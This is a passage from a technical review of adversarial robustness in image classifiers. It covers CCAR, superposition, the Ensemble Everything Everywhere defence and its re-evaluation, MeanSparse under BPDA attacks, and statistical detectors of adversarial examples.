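Samanta and colleagues then attacked networks trained on the ImageNet subset with 40% of the labels corrupted. CCAR beat ordinary training under Gaussian noise and a single-step attack, but they report that it did no better than the baseline under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. They conclude that the geometry does not stop an attack that can adjust its direction at every step. Label smoothing had failed in much the same way.

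CCAR's better-supported benefit is tolerance of wrong training labels. With 80% label noise on CIFAR-100, a linear classifier trained on CCAR's features had 74.67% accuracy, compared with 63.37% for features from ordinary training. This is useful, but it concerns mistakes in the training data, not perturbations chosen by an attacker.

### When there are too many classes for a simplex

A simplex with n vertices needs at least n − 1 dimensions, so a network with d features can arrange at most d + 1 classes in one. Language models far exceed this limit because they choose among many thousands of possible next words. An image classifier with 512 penultimate features also has too few for a simplex of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and CCAR could not give each of those classes even one feature of its own.

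In *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime*, Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues (2026) work out what replaces the simplex when n is between d + 2 and 2d, as it is in this example. They use the unconstrained features model, fix all vectors to length 1 and consider the limit in which softmax becomes extremely sharp. The best arrangements are then exactly those in which all class vectors are at least 90 degrees apart. The regime is named after the orthoplex, whose 2d vertices lie at +1 and −1 on each axis.

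Several arrangements can satisfy this condition. Six classes in four dimensions could form a tetrahedron plus a pair of opposite points at right angles to it, or two triangles in perpendicular planes. Cross-entropy is lower for the first arrangement when softmax is sharp but not infinitely sharp, and lower for the second when softmax is very soft.

When classes can no longer form a simplex, they lose little separation at first. A hundred classes in a simplex are 90.6 degrees apart, only slightly more than the 90 degrees still guaranteed without one. With more than 2d classes in d dimensions, however, at least one pair must be less than 90 degrees apart. Alcala and colleagues tested no attacks, and their model has no input, so their results describe only how the classes can be arranged.

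### Features that share directions

Crowding is worse for the individual properties a network detects, such as fur, wheels or a particular texture. A network may represent many more of these properties than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. Their directions then cannot all be at right angles. Gorton and Lewis argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) that superposition may be a major cause of adversarial vulnerability, or even the main one.

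For example, suppose that 1,000 other properties each have a cosine of 0.05, positive or negative, with the direction that represents "fur" in the network. An attacker changes each property by only 0.02, choosing the signs so that the effects add up. The value for "fur" then moves by 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 1, fifty times the change in any single property. With random signs, the effects would mostly cancel, and the value would typically move by about 0.03. Su and colleagues' experiments showed the same contrast, as noise barely moved the features but an attack of similar size moved them to another class.

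Gorton and Lewis support the argument with experiments on small artificial networks. Changing the amount of superposition in these networks changed their robustness, and adversarial training changed the amount of superposition. Adversarial training also reduced superposition in an 18-layer image network, but it alters many things at once, so the reduction could be a by-product. The evidence that superposition causes vulnerability is therefore limited to the small networks.

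CCAR stops classes from sharing features and still gave no protection against PGD, but it doesn't really test this idea because it acts only on the penultimate layer. Samanta and colleagues deliberately let properties share features within each block, and nothing in the method prevents sharing in the earlier layers, which a perturbation of the pixels affects first.

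## Letting every layer vote: Ensemble Everything Everywhere

Su and colleagues' finding about early layers suggests a defence. If an attack on the final output leaves the early layers fairly intact, a classifier could take its answer from many layers instead of one. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) built such a classifier at Google DeepMind and described it in *Ensemble everything everywhere*. They reported robust accuracies close to or above the best on RobustBench, even without adversarial training.

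### What the inner layers still recognise

Fort and Lakshminarayanan took a 152-layer network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. They then froze it and fitted a linear probe to each inner layer. Each probe is a single linear layer that maps the inner layer's features to ten class logits. On clean images, probes on deeper layers are more accurate.

Ensemble Everything Everywhere attacked the network's final output on 128 pictures, with perturbations of size 8/255, and ran the probes on the attacked pictures. The probes' accuracy dropped only slightly except at the last layers, and the probability of the attacker's target class also rose only there. When an attack makes the network call a dog a car, most of the inner features still look like those of a dog.

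They also attacked the probes one at a time. Accuracy fell to zero at the attacked layer, but the damage stayed mostly within its group of early, middle or late layers. Each layer is therefore easy to fool by itself, and the defence depends on different layers failing under different perturbations. The output codes described earlier similarly relied on their bits failing under different perturbations, but attackers found perturbations that made the bits fail together. As in Su and colleagues' experiments, an attack on the final output alone doesn't show how hard it would be to fool all the layers at once.

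Other evidence on this point is mixed. In early experiments, *Analysing adversarial attacks with linear probing* tested networks based on CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, and found that attacks changed the outputs of probes for simple concepts such as colour only in the later layers. But in *LAFEAT*, Yu, Gao and Xu (2021) attacked the seventeenth convolutional layer of an ordinary network and found that this scrambled features throughout the network and made its final answers wrong. The two studies used different networks and probes, so the separation between layers may hold only in some networks.

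### From one picture to a vote

The defence first replaces each 32-by-32 picture with four copies, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side. It scales them back to full size and stacks them, so the network receives twelve colour channels instead of three. Each copy gets random noise, a random shift of up to three pixels and small random changes in contrast and colour. Fort and Lakshminarayanan modelled this on the small, constant movements of the human eye.

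A few passes of fine-tuning teach the network to classify the whole stack. The training steps have to be very small, because larger ones can give equally good clean accuracy but much less robustness. Robust accuracy also peaks early in training and then declines.

The next stage fits a linear probe to each chosen layer, with the rest of the network frozen. If the defence averaged the probes' logits, a single huge logit from one badly fooled layer could override the others. It therefore combines the logits with a rule called CrossMax, inspired by the Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so one extravagant bid cannot set the price.

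Write z_lc for the logit that layer l gives class c. CrossMax computes

a_lc = z_lc − (largest logit in layer l)

b_lc = a_lc − (largest value of a for class c in any layer)

score of class c = the median of b_lc over the layers

The ensemble predicts the class with the highest score. The layers of a single network are not equally accurate, so for them Fort and Lakshminarayanan replace the median with the k-th highest value, usually the third.

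Suppose an attack on a cat picture has fooled only the last of three layers. Each cell of the table gives the values for cat, dog and lorry, in that order.

| Layer | Logits | After first subtraction | After second subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 3, 2, 1 | 0, −1, −2 | 0, −1, 0 |
| Middle | 4, 2, 0 | 0, −2, −4 | 0, −2, −2 |
| Last | 1, 12, 0 | −11, 0, −12 | −11, 0, −10 |
| Median | | | 0, −1, −2 |

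The plain averages of the logits are 2.67, 5.33 and 0.33, so averaging gives "dog". CrossMax gives "cat", because the last layer's extreme values never reach the median.

The second subtraction is meant to make a class win through steady support across layers instead of one outlier. As a side effect, if every layer scored "lorry" exactly 3 below its top class, all of lorry's values would become 0 and it would tie with "cat", although no layer ranked it first. Real logits rarely line up so neatly, but CrossMax does partly reward consistency, even when a class's scores are consistently low.

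The two subtractions also have to come in this order. Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested CrossMax on ten separately trained 18-layer networks at half the usual budget. Taking the median without any subtraction gave 4% robust accuracy, the published order gave 22%, and the reverse order gave 0%.

### The claimed results

The final version trains three networks. It uses CrossMax to combine the predictions from each network's layers, then uses it again to combine the three results. The table gives results for 152-layer networks with perturbations of up to 8/255, under the version of AutoAttack intended for classifiers with random components.

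| Dataset and defence | Clean | Reported robust | Stricter count |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, four resolutions only | 89.17% | 41.44% | 21.88% |
| CIFAR-10, with layer votes | 87.14% | 53.12% | 43.75% |
| CIFAR-10, three networks with layer votes | 90.20% | 71.88% | 68.75% |
| CIFAR-10, same with adversarial training | 87.00% | 78.13% | 72.65% |
| CIFAR-100, four resolutions only | 65.70% | 25.00% | 13.28% |
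| CIFAR-100, with layer votes | 65.71% | 46.29% | 30.08% |
| CIFAR-100, three networks with layer votes | 67.71% | 48.16% | 37.32% |
| CIFAR-100, same with adversarial training | 61.17% | 51.28% | 43.04% |

The leading RobustBench entries have a robust accuracy of 73.71% on CIFAR-10 and 42.67% on CIFAR-100. Fort and Lakshminarayanan therefore claimed third place on CIFAR-10 and first on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training, and first on both after light adversarial training (a few passes with a single-step attack). These places were unofficial because RobustBench excludes networks with random components.

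The reported figures come from running the attacked pictures through the network again with fresh noise. The stricter count, also in the original results, apparently counts a picture as a failure once either of the two attacks has fooled the network. For CIFAR-100 with layer votes, the two counts differ by 16 points, so on many pictures the attack had found a perturbation that worked with one draw of the noise but failed with the next. AutoAttack skips a picture in its later attacks once an earlier one succeeds, so it may never have searched for a perturbation that works with most draws.

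The stricter count is harsh on a randomized classifier, which makes some mistakes by chance. But under that count, the lead on CIFAR-10 disappears, and the lead on CIFAR-100 shrinks to 0.37 points and requires adversarial training. The samples were also small. The 78.13% figure comes from 128 pictures and has a standard error of about 3.7 points.

### Pictures made by attacking the network

As a second kind of evidence, Fort and Lakshminarayanan ran attacks of 400 gradient steps towards a chosen class, allowing changes of up to 128/255, half the brightness range. Such attacks on an ordinary network produce what looks like noise, but on their network they drew an edge through a pear to make two apples and turned a white cloud into a snowy mountain. Starting from plain grey, the same steps produced pictures that they judged easily recognisable for all 100 classes of CIFAR-100. An adversarially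 trained network that had led the CIFAR-100 list gave only suggestive patterns.

"Ensemble Everything Everywhere" proposes that a network whose adversarial examples usually make sense to people will also be robust. The idea is appealing because if an attacker has to draw an apple to make the network answer "apple", a change too small to see should not be enough.

Another experiment in the same paper gives a reason for doubt, because Fort and Lakshminarayanan also made recognisable pictures by attacking seven ordinary ImageNet classifiers together, none of which had a defence. They changed only the attack, building the perturbation as a sum of perturbations at many resolutions and adding random shifts and noise at each step. These three ingredients can therefore produce recognisable pictures from networks that are easy to fool, and the defence builds the same three into its input. The pictures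 also show only where the gradient leads, and other perturbations within the budget may fool the network without resembling anything.

### The re-evaluation

Later that year, Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr tested the defence in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024). They strengthened the attack step by step with known techniques, such as averaging gradients over the random noise. The next table gives their corrected results on 100 test pictures at 8/255.

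| Dataset | AutoAttack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 61.8% | 10.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 47.9% | 13.6% |

The two lower figures have standard errors of about three points. The CIFAR-10 result is close to the 10% expected from random guessing, but the CIFAR-100 result is well above the corresponding 1%. Some robustness may therefore remain, but much less than adversarial training provides on CIFAR-10.

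Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues found several signs of gradient masking. They plotted the loss around individual pictures, as Engstrom and colleagues had done for logit pairing, and found a surface too rough for gradient steps to follow reliably. They also tested the attack itself by altering the network slightly so that every picture was certain to have an adversarial example within the budget. A sound attack should find these examples, but the pass rate was only 60%.

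They traced part of the masking to CrossMax, and the worked example shows one way it can arise. "Cat" leads in two layers, and in each of them the first subtraction subtracts the cat logit from itself. The final cat score is therefore 0 and stays 0 under any small change to the picture, so it has no gradient. The dog score equals the early layer's dog logit minus its cat logit, so the other two layers don't affect it. If the perturbation grows until another layer supplies the median, the gradient abruptly switches to that layer. An attacker can avoid this by computing gradients through a plain average of the layers' logits and then trying the perturbation on the real classifier.

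Fort and Lakshminarayanan had looked for masking themselves. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network, they replaced the last step of CrossMax, which took the second-highest value, with an average. Robust accuracy fell from 57.81% to 39.06%, and they argued that masking would have caused a larger drop. But one would also expect a 19-point drop if the last step was hiding adversarial examples from the attack. The comparison is also between two different classifiers, and because both use the same random noise and subtractions, it cannot detect masking from those sources. Transferring perturbations from the averaged version to the original would have been a more direct test.

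The result also suggests that recognisable pictures are weak evidence of robustness. This network's gradients produced such pictures, but a better attack still removed most of its measured robustness.

### An error in the attack

The first version of the re-evaluation had reported accuracy near zero on both datasets because its attack exceeded the perturbation budget. Fort (2025) describes the mistake in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. The attack ran PGD for up to twenty rounds, starting each round from the previous round's output. The code kept each round's result within 8/255 of that starting point instead of the original picture.

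The changes therefore added up. When Fort replicated the attack, the perturbation reached about 15.8/255 in the second round, 23.6/255 in the third and 30.5/255 in the fourth. One of the published attack's perturbations measured 83/255, more than ten times the budget, and twenty rounds could reach 160/255. A change that large can make the picture unrecognizable. Fort reported the problem in December 2024, and the evaluators acknowledged it within days. The 10.9% and 13.6% come from their corrected attack. The correction raised the defense's measured accuracy somewhat but didn't change the main finding.

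The evaluators attacked a demonstration version of the defence that Fort had made public. They could not test the larger, adversarially trained networks behind the highest claims, 78.13% and 51.28%, because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released them, so those figures had no independent check.

Fort ran his own adaptive attack, within the correct budget, on a stronger version that takes votes from 54 layers of the 152-layer network. He reports a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100. The original claim for such a network was 46.29%, so if the new figure is only a little above 20%, his attack cut the claimed accuracy by about half. Liu and colleagues measured 23.85% for an 18-layer network with plain adversarial training.

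He also argues that some of the successful attacks should not count as failures. At a lecture in 2024 he showed two attacked pictures, a house that the network had classified as a road and a sea it had classified as a mountain. Given a short list of classes, most of the audience chose the network's answer. If a perturbation of 8/255 can change what a person sees in such small pictures, no classifier should be expected to reach 100% accuracy under attack. But two pictures judged against a short list are little evidence of how often this happens. The same limit also applies to every network on the leaderboard, so it cannot explain why this defence kept 10.9% on CIFAR-10 when others keep more than 70%.

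### Other ensembles under attack

The gap between AutoAttack and an adaptive attack had precedents. Yu, Gao and Xu (2022) had found in *MORA* that the best attacks of the time could not reliably evaluate defences that combine several models. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes an ensemble built to demonstrate the problem rather than proposed as a defence. The ensemble chooses its members at random and puts an extra trainable stage in front of each classifier. With adversarially trained classifiers, it kept 90.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack but 18.2% under an adaptive attack.

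*CEAR* (2026) avoids the dispute over attacks by certifying its answers mathematically, as a later section explains. It also needs a rule for how much weight to give an outlier. One version takes the geometric median of the members' outputs, which suppresses unstable predictions much as CrossMax tries to. The median worked best at small perturbation radii, where the members were confident and agreed. At larger radii, giving more weight to the stronger members worked better.

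### Inner layers as a tool for the attacker

Three years before Ensemble Everything Everywhere, Yu and colleagues had used inner layers to attack networks instead of defending them. LAFEAT freezes the defended network and trains a small linear classifier on the features of each residual block, a group of a few layers. The attack then combines the logits of one inner classifier with those of the final output:

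β · z_inner/m_inner + (1 − β) · z_output/m_output

Here m is the margin of each set of logits, and dividing by it removes the effect of their scale. PGD raises the cross-entropy of this combination, using several values of β and targeting each wrong class. Once the inner classifier is wrong, the attack concentrates on the final output. The attack still succeeds only if it fools the original network.

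LAFEAT lowered accuracy below AutoAttack's figure for all 24 published defences in the main comparison, 20 on CIFAR-10 and four on CIFAR-100. It did so even in a version that needed at most 6,000 passes through the network per picture, compared with 8,300 for AutoAttack. Most differences were small. TRADES fell from 53.08% to 52.94%, and PGD training with early stopping from 53.42% to 53.32%. The larger drops were for defences that AutoAttack had already shown to be much weaker than claimed, such as one that fell from 13.42% to 11.09%.

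The attack also has a better step-size schedule and a new loss, so inner features explain only part of its success. But Yu and colleagues tried every combination of its four main techniques on 14 defences, and adding inner features always lowered accuracy more than adding any of the others. The most useful block was usually the second to last, though for Mustafa and colleagues' prototype conformity network it was the sixth from the end.

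They also tested whether strengthening the inner layers would help the defender. They adversarially trained two networks of the same design and gave one of them extra classifiers on its inner blocks, trained on the same attacked pictures. The extra classifiers raised robust accuracy under LAFEAT from 41.05% to 41.26%, which could easily be chance, and clean accuracy from 79.56% to 83.53%. Ordinary adversarial training may already provide most of the strengthening, since it changes every layer. Bakiskan, Cekic and Madhow, in *Early Layers Are More Important For Adversarial Robustness*, found that all the layers of an adversarially trained network contribute to its robustness, the earlier ones most.

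## Erasing small deviations from the average feature: MeanSparse

*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) edits the features passing between layers of a network that has already had adversarial training, whereas most of the defences described so far change how a network learns. In a convolutional network, the features are grouped into channels. Each channel holds one filter's responses at every position in the picture and has an average value over the training set. Amini and colleagues argue that small deviations from this average carry little information about the picture but can be exploited by an attacker. Replacing every near-average value with the average should therefore remove many of the attacker's small changes while losing almost no useful information.

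### The operator

Write μ for a channel's mean over the training pictures and σ for its standard deviation. The operator changes each value x in the channel to

f(x) = μ if |x − μ| ≤ α·σ, and f(x) = x otherwise

where α is a constant that sets the width of the band around the mean. Suppose a channel has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4, and α is 0.25. The threshold is then 0.1, so the band runs from 0.1 to 0.3. A value of 0.27 becomes 0.2, while a value of 0.35 passes through unchanged. After subtracting the mean, every value in the band is exactly zero, which is where the "sparse" in the name comes from.

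The same rule solves an optimisation problem with two penalties, a fixed penalty τ for every value that differs from the mean and a penalty of half the squared change for altering a value. Keeping x gives a penalty of τ, and replacing it with μ gives ½(x − μ)². Replacement gives the smaller penalty whenever |x − μ| is less than √(2τ), so the threshold α·σ corresponds to √(2τ).

To add the operator to a trained network, the designer freezes the weights, passes once over the training data to record each channel's mean and standard deviation, and then chooses α. The operators go next to the network's activation functions, the simple non-linear steps between layers. There is no further training, so the method takes very little computation compared with the adversarial training that comes before it.

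### How much the choice of α matters

Amini and colleagues tried a range of values for α because a band that is too narrow does nothing and one that is too wide destroys information. If a channel's values follow a bell curve, the share of values in the band and the share of the channel's variance that the operator removes grow with α as follows.

| α | Values replaced by the mean | Variance removed |
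|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.0% | 0.03% |
| 0.2 | 15.9% | 0.2% |
| 0.25 | 19.7% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 38.3% | 3.1% |
| 1 | 68.3% | 19.9% |

If a channel's values follow a bell curve, the operator at α = 0.25 overwrites a fifth of them but removes only 0.4% of the variance, because the overwritten values were already close to the mean. Real channels need not follow a bell curve, but in practice clean accuracy still falls only slightly. The six MeanSparse networks that Croce and colleagues list in the RobustBench software package have clean accuracy 0.03 to 0.12 points lower than the networks they came from.

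Robust accuracy is a less reliable guide for choosing α, because the value that scores best under a gradient attack may be the one that hides gradients best.

### The claimed gains

The first version of the paper, from June 2024, reported two records under AutoAttack. The operator raised robust accuracy from 71.07% to 72.08% on CIFAR-10, but only from 59.56% to 59.64% on ImageNet, a difference of four images among the 5,000 that RobustBench uses for that dataset. Later results showed larger gains, from 73.71% to 75.28% on CIFAR-10, from 42.67% to 44.78% on CIFAR-100, and from 59.56% to 62.12% on ImageNet. The attack budget was 8/255 on the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 on ImageNet.

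Unlike in many of the earlier comparisons, the networks with and without the operator share every weight. Differences in architecture, training data or early stopping therefore cannot explain the gain, which can only come from the operator or the quality of the attack.

Amini and colleagues also acknowledge that the operator does not help networks with ordinary training. This fits what Su and colleagues saw in such networks, where an attack within the usual budget moved an image's features into another class. Changes that large fall outside the band around the mean, so the operator leaves them unchanged. MeanSparse could therefore only refine robustness that adversarial training had already provided.

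### Why gradient attacks have trouble

The operator's derivative is zero inside the band, where its output is constant, and one outside it. When an attack computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, values inside a band therefore pass no gradient back through the operator.

Flat stretches alone do not defeat gradient attacks. The usual activation function also has one, because it sets negative values to zero, and PGD works well on networks that use it. But that function rises gradually from the edge of its flat stretch, whereas the MeanSparse operator jumps. In the channel above, a value of 0.299 becomes 0.2, while a value of 0.301 stays at 0.301. An input change of 0.002 therefore changes the output by 0.101, and the gradient on either side of the edge does not reflect the jump.

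The bell-curve model shows how much this hides. Suppose an attack raises every value in a channel by the same tiny amount d, with α = 0.25. The 80.3% of values outside the band rise by d. Most of those inside stay where they are, but a few cross the upper edge and jump from μ to μ + 0.25σ. Others enter across the lower edge and jump from μ − 0.25σ to μ. The share of values crossing each edge is 0.387·d/σ, so the jumps add

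2 × (0.387·d/σ) × 0.25σ = 0.193·d

to the average movement, which comes to 0.803·d + 0.193·d = 0.996·d. The operator has reduced the attacker's average effect on the channel by 0.4%, but the gradient omits the jumps and indicates a reduction of 19.7%. The same is true if d varies from value to value, provided it does not depend on how far each value is from the mean.

For a single value, the operator can make an attack harder or easier. Suppose that the network predicts "cat" as long as this channel's output stays below 0.28, and that the value is 0.27. The attacker has to raise the value by 0.01 without the operator, but by slightly more than 0.03 with it, because the output stays at 0.2 until the value passes 0.3. The attacker also has no gradient to guide the change. Now suppose that "cat" requires an output above 0.25 and the value is 0.31. The attacker has to lower the value by 0.06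 without the operator, but by only 0.01 with it, because the output drops to 0.2 when the value reaches 0.3.

### The tests in the original paper

Amini and colleagues knew that the MeanSparse operator could mask gradients, so they checked with Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. But this check is unlikely to expose masking that raises measured accuracy by only two or three points. On the adversarially trained 18-layer network that Kanai and colleagues tested, which didn't have the operator, Square Attack left 54.5% accuracy, over eight points more than the 46.1% left by the best gradient attack.

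They also ran PGD for 50 steps and designed an adaptive attack of their own, and neither led them to withdraw the claim. Extra steps help little when part of the gradient is missing at every step. An adaptive attack can have the same problem, even if it takes account of every threshold, because differentiating through the operator itself gives a zero derivative for each value inside a band. To avoid this, the attack has to replace the operator's derivative with something more informative.

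BPDA, described in the opening section, does this by substituting a smoother function in the gradient computation only. The natural substitute here is the identity function, whose derivative is one everywhere. It is a good approximation over longer distances because when a value moves from the mean to any point outside the band, the output changes by exactly as much as the input. In the first cat example, BPDA would keep pushing the value of 0.27 upwards until it crossed 0.3.

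### Results with BPDA

RobustBench obtained its best known values for the three CIFAR networks in the table by running both versions of Auto-PGD with BPDA. The base is the same network without the operator.

| Dataset and base network | Base | MeanSparse, AutoAttack | MeanSparse, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
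| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| ImageNet, Swin-L | 59.56% | 62.12% | 58.92% |

All four gains disappear, and each network ends up below its base. The ImageNet figure comes from the tables that Croce and colleagues publish with their software. The attack isn't named there, but the CIFAR entries match the BPDA results, so the ImageNet network was probably tested with BPDA too. According to the tables, ImageNet results can fluctuate slightly between software versions, but that could hardly explain a drop of 3.2 points.

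Two more networks in the same tables show the same pattern. ConvNeXt-L, a second ImageNet network, has 58.22% with the operator and 58.48% without it. A CIFAR-10 network, under the ℓ2 budget of 0.5, has 84.33% with it and 84.97% without it.

It is less certain that the operator does harm. Five of the six deficits are between 0.26 and 0.64 points, and the MeanSparse networks faced attacks that their bases did not, which can only lower their best known values. But extra attacks on a base network may not lower its accuracy much. The one RobustBench lists for the CIFAR-100 base lowered it by 0.01 points. The remaining deficit, 2.13 points on the second CIFAR-10 network, is large enough that the operator probably did make that network easier to fool. The jumps at the edges of the band are a plausible cause.

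The lower figures have been public for some time. They appear in a copy of the RobustBench documentation that was last updated in March 2025, according to the repository's record. In January 2026 the *MeanSparse* code page still gave the AutoAttack results, and Amini and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to the lower figures.

### Why most of the robustness survived

AutoAttack can raise a warning when its result looks unreliable, and RobustBench shows these warnings in a separate column. The MeanSparse networks have none. They also satisfy the rule that a network's gradients must generally be non-zero, because only some of the values in each channel fall inside the band. This partial masking is hard to spot from the outside because it leaves enough gradient for the attack to work almost normally. It inflates the result by only two or three points, about the size of a typical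 advance on the leaderboard.

A similar operator did much worse in an older entry on the same list. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (2020) keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero, so its output also has jumps, which occur when one value overtakes another. Its network is the one from the opening section that did much worse after more restarts of Square Attack, and AutoAttack did raise the warning for it. RobustBench also cites an adaptive evaluation that found 0.16% robust accuracy for an adversarially trained 18-layer network with the same operator.

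The difference probably comes from when the operator is added. With k-Winners-Take-All, the operator is present during adversarial training, so misleading gradients weaken the attacks that the network learns to resist. Thermometer encoding seems to have damaged adversarial training in the same way. MeanSparse adds its operator after training, when the base network has already learned from attacks with accurate gradients. The network's weights do not change afterwards, so a better attack removes the apparent gain but leaves most of the original robustness.

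## Spotting attacks from unusual logits and features

MeanSparse, like most of the defences described so far, tries to give an attacked picture its correct label. A detector, whose task looks easier, leaves the network as it is, computes some statistic of the features or logits, and rejects the picture if the value is unusual. Some methods also try to restore the original label. If attacks leave a recognisable trace in the features, a designer could protect a network without retraining it and with little loss of clean accuracy.

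### False alarms and missed attacks

A detector raises a false alarm when it rejects an ordinary picture, and it misses an attack when it accepts an attacked picture that the network misclassifies. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake and increases the other, so judging a detector requires both rates. Suppose a detector catches 99% of attacks with 1% false alarms, and one picture in 1,000 is an attack. Out of 100,000 pictures, it rejects 99 attacked ones and 999 ordinary ones, so only about 9% of the pictures it rejects are attacked.

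To compare detectors with ordinary classifiers, Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, uses a single measure. A detector is robust on a picture if it accepts the clean version and labels it correctly, and if it rejects or correctly labels every perturbed copy within the budget. The first condition rules out a detector that rejects everything. Many papers report only separate rates, but these give a bound:

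robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − (false alarms + missed attacks + clean error)

The bound holds only if missed attacks are measured using the strongest possible attack. Most of the papers Tramèr surveyed used a few fixed attacks instead.

### Density, dimension and distance

Feinman and colleagues proposed in 2017 to measure how crowded the feature space is around a picture. Their kernel density score compares the picture's penultimate features h(x) with those of the N training pictures s in the class that the network predicts:

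KDE(x) = (1/N) · Σ_s exp( −‖h(x) − h(s)‖² / σ² )

A training picture with nearly the same features adds almost 1 to the sum, and a distant one adds almost 0. σ sets the distance scale. The detector rejects pictures with low scores because an attack may push a cat's features into the dog region without bringing them close to those of real dogs.

Local intrinsic dimension, which Ma and colleagues applied to adversarial examples in 2018, uses the distances from a picture to its k nearest neighbours in a batch of clean pictures. If r_i is the distance to the i-th nearest,

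LID(x) = −1 / [ (1/k) · Σ_i log(r_i/r_k) ]

When points are spread evenly through d dimensions, the number within a distance r grows as r^d, and the formula gives roughly d. Three neighbours at distances of 1, 2 and 4 give 1.44, while three at 3, 3.5 and 4 give 7.12. The second value is higher because all three distances are close to the largest, as is typical in many dimensions, where most points lie near the outer edge. Adversarial examples made with existing attacks had higher values than ordinary pictures. The detector is a simple classifier trained on the values from every layer.

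Lee and colleagues' 2018 detector measures how far the features are from the nearest class mean, taking into account how features normally vary:

M(x) = min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the mean for class c (under neural collapse, these means form a simplex), and Σ is the covariance matrix of the features around their class means. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance.

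Suppose there are only two features, each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Then

Σ = [ 1, 0.8 ; 0.8, 1 ] and Σ⁻¹ = (1/0.36) · [ 1, −0.8 ; −0.8, 1 ]

and a deviation of (a, b) from a class mean has the score (a² + b² − 1.6ab)/0.36. Put the cat mean at (0, 0). A picture with features (1, 1) scores 0.4/0.36 = 1.1, while one with features (1, −1) scores 3.6/0.36 = 10. Both are equally far from the mean in the ordinary sense, but the second breaks the usual pattern in which the two features rise and fall together. If each class follows a two-dimensional bell curve, the share of its pictures that score above t is e^(−t/2). A threshold of 9.2 therefore gives 1% false alarms, and the detector accepts the first picture and rejects the second.

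If the dog mean is at (6, 0), an attack on a cat image that stops as soon as the label changes to dog leaves the features near (3, 0), halfway between the cat and dog means, with a score of about 25. An attack that keeps raising the network's confidence might overshoot to (12, 0), which scores 100. The detector rejects both. But an attack that ends at (5.5, −0.3) scores only 0.3, because those features are typical of a dog.

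### Adding noise and repairing logits

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, tested how stable the logits are. For the predicted class y and each other class i, they add random noise η to the picture and measure how much class i gains on y:

G_i(x) = average over η of [ z_i(x + η) − z_y(x + η) ] − [ z_i(x) − z_y(x) ]

They standardise this shift using its mean and standard deviation on clean training pictures, and reject a picture if its standardised shift for any class exceeds a threshold.

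Suppose an attacked cat picture has logits of 3 for cat and 8 for dog, and with noise they average 4.5 and 6. The gap shrinks from 5 to 1.5, a shift of 3.5. For an ordinary dog picture whose logits go from 1 and 6 to 1.1 and 5.9, the shift is only 0.2. Roth and colleagues attribute the difference to how close attacked pictures lie to their originals. On CIFAR-10, that distance was typically less than a tenth of the distance to any other picture, so noise tends to move the logits back towards the original class. It rarely moves them far enough to change the answer, so adding noise and classifying again is not a defence by itself.

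On a wide CIFAR-10 network, the test detected 99.1% of PGD examples at 8/255, with 0.2% false alarms. After a second classifier trained on the shifts corrected the labels, accuracy was 92.7% under attack and 96.0% on clean pictures. Roth and colleagues also tried an attack designed to counter the test, which averaged its gradients over 100 noisy copies. The detection rate fell to 71.4%, with 4.5% false alarms, and accuracy after correction to 56.0%.

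Li, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Adversarial Attacks by Correcting logits*, try to recover the correct label from the logits alone. Their repair network takes the 1,000 logits of an ImageNet classifier, passes them through a hidden layer of 10,000 units and outputs 1,000 corrected logits. They trained it on logits from clean pictures and from pictures attacked with ten steps of PGD at 16/255. On a 50-layer network, the correction raised accuracy under this attack from 0.00% to 72.39% but lowered accuracy on clean pictures from 76.13% to 73.85%.

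On another network, DenseNet-121, accuracy on attacked pictures after correction was 88.29%, far above the network's 74.47% on clean pictures without correction. The accuracy is probably higher because the repair network has learned to infer the true label from the perturbation, which the attacker computes using that label. Li and colleagues compare the effect to label leaking, in which adversarially trained networks do better on attacked pictures than on clean ones.

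The trace differs from one attack to another. On 1,000 test pictures, a repair network trained on PGD recovered 75.4% of PGD examples but only 10.3% of those from Carlini and Wagner's attack. A repair network trained on DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation, recovered no PGD examples. Li and colleagues found that the correction relied on a few classes unrelated to the picture, most often "manhole cover". Lowering the logits of those classes by 20 almost always made the correction fail. An attacker could make lowering those logits part of the attack's goal, but Li and colleagues report no test against an attacker who knew about the repair network.

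### Ten detectors and an informed attacker

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers. They considered an attacker unaware of the detector, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows the method but not the trained detector. Even against the unaware attacker, six of the ten did much worse than their designers had believed, mostly because the original tests had used weak attacks. Against the fully informed attacker, five gave no extra robustness, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple data.

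To attack the kernel density detector, Carlini and Wagner searched for a picture x′ that minimises

‖x − x′‖² + c · [ ℓ(x′) + max(−log KDE(x′) − κ, 0) ]

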